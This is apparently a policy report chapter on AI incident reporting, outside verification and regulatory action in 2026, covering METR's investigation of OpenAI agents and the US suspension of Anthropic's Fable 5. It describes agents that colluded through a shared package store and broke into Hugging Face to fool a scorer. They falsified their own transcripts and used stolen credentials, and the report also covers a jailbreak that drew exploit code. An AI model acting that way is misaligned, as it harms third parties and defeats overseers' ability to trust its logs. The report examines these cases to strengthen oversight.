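The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of the Hugging Face incident, and that none of them triggered SB 53. More cases emerged in the following months. Reuters, for example, linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, an incident the company had not disclosed.

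OpenAI filed no formal EU report about an incident known as RubyGems, which is also the name of a public repository for Ruby software. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv for its article *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, adding that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The headline presents this as a failure to follow the Act, but according to the text, the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Informal contact may have given officials the facts they needed, but it doesn't have the Code's fixed deadlines or produce a final report that officials can compare with reports from other companies.

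Another OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI has apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation.

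A rule based on reasonable belief, like New York's, is designed to prevent that kind of wait. But New York's law would not have helped Australia, because it generally does not cover an intrusion that injures nobody. The state laws also require developers to report to American authorities, but not to warn the victim. Governments can fix part of the problem themselves by publishing a contact address for AI incidents and checking it every day.

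Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. A company can have good reasons to warn victims and fix weaknesses before it announces an incident, so a delay in telling the public is less serious than a delay in telling the victims. Still, two months is a long time for other developers to keep running similar tests without knowing what happened.

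The Gemini case also raises the question of who should report an incident when an outside laboratory is running the test. SB 53 requires a developer to report any critical safety incident involving its frontier models, wherever it happens, but the laboratory may notice an incident before the developer knows about it. The law does not require the laboratory to tell anyone unless it is a frontier developer reporting on its own model. Developers can write contracts that require testers to notify them immediately of any access to outside systems.

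### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI published its brief on 18 September, after the Hugging Face incident had exposed many of these gaps. It recommends that governments:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways of attributing an agent's actions
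5. specify what data developers must preserve
6. try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly
7. require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry

Some of these recommendations would change less than they appear to. SB 53 already covers internal use, and its reporting form has a question about it. California missed the Hugging Face incident because the law's definition of an incident is so demanding, and adding the words "internal use" would not have helped. The second recommendation matters more in the EU, where OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the AI Act does not apply to tests of unreleased models.

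The fourth would have helped Hugging Face directly. The company could see that an autonomous agent was attacking it, but OpenAI had to establish whose agent it was. Without attribution, a victim does not know whom to ask for help, and a regulator that hears from the victim does not know which developer to question.

### Near misses and over-reporting

Near misses are valuable mainly because there are so many of them. In one hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. At that ratio, an industry with 60 near misses a year would have one harmful event every five years on average. A regulator that collected near-miss reports would have about 300 cases to study in that time, rather than the single case it would get from reports of harm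 alone. The ratio for AI incidents may differ, and nobody can estimate it without collecting the reports.

The Hugging Face break-in harmed a company, so it was not a near miss, though the harm was much less than the state laws require. If a law added near misses but kept the $1 billion threshold, officials would still argue over whether a minor intrusion "could have" become a catastrophe.

The main drawback of a broad definition is that it produces too many trivial reports. If ten developers each recorded 200 events a week that might count as near misses, such as a model trying to open a file it has no permission to read, they would send the regulator 104,000 reports a year. If an official spent half an hour on each, reading them would take nearly 30 full-time staff, and the few important reports would be easy to miss. Developers' engineers would also spend time filling in forms when they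 could be fixing problems.

A vague threshold can also let companies avoid reporting. When the US road safety regulator's rules were unclear about which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, the companies denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One later recalled its cars for the same fault the regulator had identified. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies failed to report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole, according to research cited by Wei and Heim.

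Arnold and Llerena would have companies report information that is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They suggest including unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security measures. This targets the right information, but a company could easily claim that it had expected an event it did not report. Arnold and Llerena would also let regulators refine the categories over time, which would help.

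A simpler rule would require a developer to report whenever one of its models gains access to a computer system outside the company without the owner's permission. Engineers can usually tell from logs whether this has happened, without judging whether the model was deceptive or how much the risk of catastrophe has grown. The rule would cover much of what went wrong in 2026, including the Hugging Face, Medicare and Gemini incidents. Developers could report failed attempts as a quarterly count with a few detailed examples, which would show trends without overwhelming the regulator with individual reports. The rule would miss dangers that involve no break-in, such as a model that helps a customer design a weapon, so legislators would need other reporting requirements for those.

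### Keeping the records

SB 53's reporting provisions don't require developers to preserve the logs of an incident. If the logs are lost, it may be impossible to check the incident report later, which would limit its use.

The questions that experts asked after the Hugging Face break-in give a good idea of what to preserve. Arnold and Llerena collected several, some of them from the researcher Stephen Casper. They wanted to know how well OpenAI had secured the test environment, what instructions and incentives it had given the agents, how the models' safeguards differed from those in public products, and how long it took staff to detect and stop the attack. To answer these questions, an investigator needs:

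- the exact model versions and the instructions they received
- the settings of the test environment and of any safeguards
- a complete record of the agents' actions
- the times at which alerts appeared and staff responded
- earlier incidents of the same kind

The record of the agents' actions needs special protection because OpenAI's agents had falsified some of their own logs. The developer should keep a copy that the agents cannot alter, preferably produced by a separate system. Privacy is a smaller obstacle here than for public chatbots, since the logs of an internal test contain few or no customer conversations. Storage costs money, but the developer could delete routine logs after a fixed period and preserve them only when something goes wrong. That period should be long enough to cover incidents that are discovered late. According to Mission Local, OpenAI had acknowledged detecting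 irregular activity in May, two months before the public heard about the break-in.

### Protecting companies that report

A developer that reports an incident may attract investigations, lawsuits and bad publicity that it might have avoided by staying silent. Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, cooperative companies will get more scrutiny than uncooperative ones. OpenAI's experience supports this. After disclosing the Hugging Face incident, it faced questions from the AI Office, members of Congress and California's Attorney General. Much of this scrutiny was deserved, but it may discourage other developers from reporting.

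A safe harbour is a promise that the authorities will not use a report against the company or person that made it, if that company or person meets certain conditions. The best-known example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it on behalf of the FAA, removes details that identify the reporter, and has no power to punish airlines. With some exceptions, the FAA cannot use the reports for enforcement.

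The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, but it did much worse. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI. Developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical information. They also have almost no labour unions, which help to run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes. A close relationship between the regulator and the industry could also make officials too sympathetic to the companies.

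AI developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have voluntarily agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats to their models and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute describes this agreement in *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) but found it unclear how companies carry it out. The shared information may help other developers, but it does not automatically reach a government or a public buyer.

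In 2024, Kolt and colleagues recommended liability protection to reassure developers that feared legal consequences from reporting. They also suggested that developers in a voluntary scheme pay a sum in advance and get it back gradually as they take part in good faith. This would give a company a financial reason to keep reporting after its first embarrassing incident.

How much protection developers need depends on the legal risk they face. Fischer and Presta point out that the main US law against hacking requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access, which is hard to show when an AI agent acted without instructions. If developers already face little risk of prosecution, broad immunity would give them a large benefit in return for information that the law could require anyway. Developers would still have reason to fear civil lawsuits and penalties for breaking their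 own safety frameworks.

A sensible safe harbour would therefore be narrow. It could stop the regulator from basing a penalty on a prompt and complete report of a near miss. Victims could still sue, and the regulator could still act on evidence from other sources. A company that reported late, left out important facts or ignored an earlier warning of the same kind would lose the protection. Employees need separate protection, because they may fear retaliation from the company as well as punishment by the state.

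Who receives these reports could matter as much as the legal terms. NASA worked well as a recipient partly because airlines had nothing to fear from it. The UK AI Security Institute is in a similar position because it is not a regulator and already handles sensitive information from developers. CAISI has the technical knowledge to do the same job in the United States, but companies may hesitate to report their mistakes to an office with such close ties to the White House.

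## Checking what developers say

A developer can file every report on time and still mislead officials, by accident or on purpose. Regulators and buyers have five main ways to detect this, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

| Method | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading for gaps | A few days of an expert's time | Anything the developer left out without a trace |
| Asking for raw data | Secure storage, and people or software to read it | Events that nobody logged or that the search did not find |
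| Repeating a test | Computing power and access to the same model | Flaws in the test itself |
| Outside investigation with inside access | Days or months of work by scarce experts | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Reports from staff | Legal protection and a secure channel | Problems that staff overlook or are afraid to report |

Staff reports come last because insiders are the most likely to reveal something a company is hiding. But officials cannot order a staff report, so most checking starts with the developer's own documents.

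### Reading for gaps

The reviewer marks which questions in the original request the developer answered, partly answered or skipped, then compares the answers with the developer's earlier reports and with what outsiders have published. Missing totals and unexplained start and end dates are often signs of an omission.

Readers can also overlook serious facts that a developer has disclosed. When Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August, most press coverage led with the company's higher estimate of the risk from misaligned models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to a later section, where Anthropic disclosed that it had not run its biological weapons filters on contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. An official who read only the executive summary and the news could have missed this.

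### Asking for the raw data

A request for raw data can expose a mistake before anyone outside the company reads it. Anthropic had AI agents search about 141,000 test transcripts and found three break-ins, which it disclosed in July 2026. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit evaluator, staff found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

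Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The company found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

That result depends on the first scan, because Claude never reviewed the other 472 million transcripts. An authority could ask for a random sample of those. If it read 3,000 and found no break-ins, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the break-in rate at 0.1%, or about 472,000 transcripts. Random sampling can therefore reveal a badly broken filter, but not confirm that the filter caught every break-in. For rare events, a second search that works differently is better, such as one that starts from network records instead of transcripts.

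### Repeating a test

An authority that reruns a developer's test has to allow for chance. Suppose a developer reports that 2% of its model's answers were harmful. Officials repeat the test with 200 trials and find nine harmful answers, or 4.5%. If the true rate were 2%, they would see nine or more about one time in 50. This result is good reason to ask the developer for an explanation, but it doesn't prove the report was false.

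The developer might reply that officials tested a different version. To settle this, the authority can ask the developer to submit a cryptographic hash of the model file with the original results. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the code. The authority also needs hashes of the filters and instructions used with the model.

A rerun will reproduce any weakness in the original test. If the model recognised the test the first time, it will probably do so again. Officials should therefore add new questions of their own. They also need a usable copy of the model, which may not be available after an incident. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in, so the outside investigators could not query it.

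### METR's six days at OpenAI

Those investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who worked as a contractor for METR. On 29 July 2026, OpenAI agreed to give them access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and methods.

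The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company invited them back twice to deal with questions and gaps in the data. They first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, OpenAI used a simpler search, for any agent that had used the main message board, and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, including some from the first set. The investigators ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

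The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of capture-the-flag tasks in which a model must exploit one specified flaw in a program to get hidden text, called a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages.

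Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag, or answer, for any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so they began looking for a way to fool this check, which OpenAI was not actually running. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. Early accounts had said that they wanted the answers to the test, which they could already calculate.

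The agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. Some also learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. About 7% of the transcripts contained such false entries, and those the investigators saw were all small experiments.

Wijk and colleagues checked how complete their data was by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it. An authority can use this method whenever it has two records of the same events.

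They could not rule out that:

- agents had hidden some actions too well for anyone to notice
- agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it, since by then they had gained wide access to the systems that held it
- a small share of the activity came from models other than the two they identified
- the AI model that helped with the analysis had lied to them

The last doubt arose because the investigators had too much to read themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if each had only one million, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to finish them. The investigators therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading, with about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI.

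GPT-5.6 Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. It once overlooked a large amount of data for a chart, and another time it invented differences between two datasets. The investigators caught these errors and expect they missed others. Greenblatt called the exercise a "slop-vestigation", according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

### One company as subject, tool and funder

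The Next Web's article points out that OpenAI was the subject of this investigation and also supplied the tool and the money.

OpenAI was the subject of the investigation and chose the dates it covered, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI staff have said that agents were already using unsanctioned message boards in May and that the agents broke further into the company's own systems after 13 July, but the investigators did not examine either period. They also agreed to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate, which a regulator would particularly want to know.

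The use of GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts matters because the model also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not make clear that this was deceptive. A tendency to excuse the agents would skew the readings of all 1,300 transcripts in the same direction, whereas random mistakes tend to cancel out.

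The money did not pay anyone's salary, and METR accepts no payment from companies for such assessments. But OpenAI controlled how much the investigators could read in the time they had, and raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the last. A less helpful company could have kept the original limit and still claimed to be cooperating.

METR also depends on companies' goodwill for its next investigation. Wijk and colleagues write that they were aware of the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

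Nothing in the investigators' account suggests that OpenAI abused its position. The company said that the transcripts were unredacted, the investigators saw no sign otherwise, and the findings were embarrassing for OpenAI. The investigation is good evidence about what the agents did and why, but it does not show whether OpenAI has fixed the problem. METR did not see OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* before publication or check its claims, although the report mentions METR's work and could give the impression that METR had approved it.

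The tool is the easiest of these problems to fix. A model from another company, or an open-weight model running on OpenAI's computers, could read a tenth of the transcripts, and investigators could closely examine those where the two models' results differed. At the same price per transcript, the second reading would cost about $40,000.

### Accepting a conclusion and rejecting the argument

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling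 out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

These judgements are compatible because Anthropic's argument has several parts. Among other things, the company claims that its models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the possible harm. A reviewer can doubt the claims about misalignment and safeguards and still conclude that the models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

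The invented figures below show why the difference matters. Each overall risk is the three chances multiplied together.

| | Developer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is dangerously misaligned | 1% | 20% |
| Chance that safeguards then fail | 10% | 50% |
| Chance that the model is then able to cause a catastrophe | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Overall risk | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| Overall risk if the chance of that ability rises to 50% | 0.05% | 5% |

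The developer and the reviewer would both call the risk from the present model low. When the developer trains a much more capable model, its argument still implies a risk of 1 in 2,000, but the reviewer estimates 1 in 20. An official who recorded only that the reviewer agreed the present risk was low would be badly misled about the next model.

METR described its review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report made METR think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

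### What access like an employee's adds

Outside evaluators can see much more if a developer treats them like staff. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that six researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR had already tried a broader exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

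METR published two documents in November after seeing extensive private data from Anthropic. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The point about the threshold is more useful to a regulator than a general statement that risk is low, because it concerns a specific promise by the company.

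METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how little of this evidence may reach the public. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table describing important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what it means. A regulator with legal powers should use such a table as a list of evidence to request.

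### Why auditors go soft

An auditor hired by a company wants that company to hire it again. A harsh report may drive away that client and others, while a lenient one seldom hurts the auditor unless a disaster follows. This can affect the result even if the auditor never lies, because AI audits involve many judgement calls, such as whether a test was thorough enough, and each can go slightly in the client's favour.

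The best evidence comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire and pay private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there with 473 plants. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

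Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The more honest reports also led plants to reduce their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations.

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Its findings also may not fully apply to AI. A second technician can repeat a chimney measurement with the same instrument, but two competent evaluators may disagree about how to measure a model's ability to deceive. That makes repeat checks harder and a lenient AI auditor more difficult to detect.

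METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment, but critics see others. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work from the same research centre as METR. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can end its access at any time. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but banks cannot remove those examiners.

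### Who should choose and pay

| Arrangement | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses and pays | It can start at once, and the auditor gets access easily | The auditor may fear losing the client |
| The state chooses and pays | The auditor has no client to please | Budgets, public-sector pay and politics can weaken the work |
| Developers pay a levy, and a public body assigns the auditor | The money is steady, and no developer can drop its auditor | It needs a law, and a body that resists pressure from the industry |

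Developers can argue that nobody else has the access or the money to check their claims. The argument about access is strong, because few people can evaluate a frontier model and no US state law yet gives outsiders access close to what METR has at Anthropic. If governments banned every arrangement that a developer controls, they would lose most of the independent evidence they have now.

The point about money is much weaker. If ten developers each had revenue just over $500 million, the threshold in the state laws, and paid 0.1% of it, they would raise about $5 million a year. That would cover the computing for twelve investigations like METR's, but not the staff. At the same rate, Alphabet alone would pay more than $300 million, so a real levy could be set far lower. Anthropic has itself suggested government or pooled funding to keep evaluators independent, according to an analysis of an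 earlier draft of SB 813 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

A levy combined with random assignment of auditors would come closest to the system that worked in Gujarat. Until a government creates one, developers that pay for their own audits can adopt parts of it. The developer and auditor can agree on a fixed fee for several years, give up any veto over publication, and let a regulator send a second team to repeat part of the work.

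### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

On 9 September 2026 California enacted two laws about who may verify AI. Neither requires a developer to hire anyone.

SB 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets up a system for certifying independent verification organisations. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for certification and decide how organisations apply for it and how they can lose it, so the first certificates may come later. Applicants must show technical expertise and describe the tests and methods they plan to use.

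An organisation may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but its pay must not depend on the result. It may still fear that an unfavourable result will lose it next year's contract. Each organisation must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but it doesn't have to report its findings on any particular company.

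Developers may still hire a certified organisation for their own protection. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, SB 813 makes an audit under the state's standards relevant to the case, though not conclusive. A weak audit would be cheaper for a company and might look just as good to a jury, so the value of these audits depends heavily on how strict the agency's criteria are.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct what the law calls covered audits, and anyone will be able to report an auditor's misconduct. The agency running the register can investigate, remove an auditor from it and refer the case to the Attorney General. In 2025 the agency estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB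 1405* (2025).

The bill's conflict-of-interest rules became weaker as it progressed. An earlier draft would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. According to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could join the company as soon as the audit ends.

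Business groups had objected that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards. The two laws are a reasonable answer, since requiring developers to hire auditors achieves little if nobody is qualified. But California will list verifiers before it requires developers to use them, while Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. The Illinois auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, and the developer must publish a summary of the auditor's findings. In Illinois the developer chooses the auditor, whereas under California's AB 1 the state would choose.

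### Reports from staff

Employees may know things that a company doesn't show an auditor, such as that it dropped a test because the results were bad, or what colleagues argued about before a release. But employees who speak risk their jobs and sometimes a great deal of money. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of vested equity if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped those terms.

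California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to silence them. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform directors and officers every quarter.

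These protections leave out many people who might notice a problem. A product engineer who discovers a falsified test result may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 does not cover contractors, and it does not protect someone who goes to a journalist. The required level of danger is another obstacle. An OpenAI employee who wanted to report the irregular activity the company detected in May would have had to judge whether it pointed to a catastrophe or a breach of the law. Cal OES did not think even the later break-in had to be reported.

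In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened a secure online channel where whistleblowers can report anonymously. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act. The Directive protects a wider group than SB 53 does, including contractors, former employees and job applicants, and it applies even when a breach poses no danger of catastrophe.

It does require reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach of EU law. An employee worried about an unreleased model would face the unsettled question of whether the Act covers testing at all. Most employees of the largest developers also work in the United States, where a European law offers little help to someone who has lost a job. Anonymity may not help much either if only five people knew about the test.

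Staff can also be mistaken or know only part of what happened. Officials should treat a report as a reason to use the other methods. The most useful reports identify a particular document, test or date. The AI Office can then demand the relevant record from the company, preferably as one item in a longer list so that the request doesn't reveal the source.

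## From evidence to a decision

Once a regulator has checked a developer's evidence, it has to decide whether to act, how strongly and how fast. In June 2026 the US government made such a decision within about a day of hearing about a flaw, and two of the world's most capable models went offline. Officials had not published a standard for when they would take such action.

### Responses and their triggers

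Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards stop people from using a model for cyberattacks. The table lists what a regulator can do with evidence about that claim, with an example of what could trigger each response.

| Response | Example of a trigger | Cost if the evidence is misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Close the file | The developer answered every question, and outside attackers failed within an agreed time | A dangerous model stays in use |
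| Ask for more | The developer's test and an outside test disagree | A few weeks of delay |
| Require a fix | Attackers get one type of dangerous help | More refusals of harmless requests |
| Limit access | Attackers get several types of dangerous help, and a fix will take weeks | Ordinary customers lose the model |
| Delay or withdraw | The help goes well beyond what other available models give, and limiting access would not contain it | Everyone loses the model, including people who defend computer systems |
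| Fine | The developer gave a false or incomplete answer | An honest company pays for a misunderstanding |
| Warn others | Other models probably have the same weakness | Attackers may hear of it |
| Change the rules | Several developers have the same problem, and no rule covers it | Companies spend money on a useless rule |

A regulator can combine these measures, for example by requiring a fix and fining the company for having hidden the flaw, but it needs the legal power to carry out each one. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, while California's emergency services office can do little more than pass on a report. The state's shutdown power is still a proposal.

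Regulators should set the triggers for action, like the pass mark for a test, before they see any results. Otherwise, if testers get past the safeguards in 3 of 200 attempts, the developer will call 1.5% low, an official may call it alarming, and the two sides will negotiate until the launch date leaves no time to continue. Senior officials without a plan may instead respond to a frightening result with whichever power is most readily available.

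When triggers are fixed, a developer can train its model to stay just below a known limit, and the list of triggers may omit dangers that emerge later. A regulator can allow for this by letting officials depart from the triggers if they give written reasons. It should also settle in advance who decides, how long the developer has to respond and what evidence would end a restriction.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

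On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was released to the public with strong safeguards, while selected partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards so that they could find and repair weaknesses in software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations had helped to attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

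Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way past them. By Anthropic's account, they asked Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of frontier models from all companies.

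Accounts of the next day differ on what officials asked for and how much time they gave. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and allowed 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without details. An official said the two sides had already been talking for hours, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). According to Digital Today's summary of Politico's account, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily within 24 hours. White House adviser David Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A source close to the company denied this in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The length of the deadline matters because a developer can confirm a flaw in a day, and perhaps block it temporarily, but would hardly have time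 to read the report in 90 minutes.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees in the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department regularly sends such letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular customers. The department had never sent one this broad. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according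 to a Reuters story by Freifeld. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

The government was already worried about who was using the Mythos models. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's finding may therefore have triggered the decision without being the main reason for it.

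Anthropic responded to the finding by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model answers. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

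On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic's best defence was a comparison with other models. Several models less capable than Fable 5, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. If the comparison is right, attackers lost almost nothing when Fable 5 went offline. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and only on the tasks in Amazon's report. Someone who used the same trick on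 harder targets might have got much more out of Fable 5 than a weaker model. Government testers could have checked this in a few days.

### What the government left unexplained

On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked which technical tests the decision was based on, whether officials had held every model to the same standard, and who could restore access and by what criteria.

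Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, answered a few similar questions at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he denied that the decision was based on a phone call and said it reflected "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He named CAISI as the office that does such assessments, and confirmed that no interagency review took place, because this kind of letter doesn't require one.

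His answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Perhaps officials thought that even very strong safeguards were too weak for a model this capable, or perhaps they cared mainly about who had access to Mythos. They haven't said which, so other developers cannot tell whether to spend money on better safeguards or on stricter customer checks.

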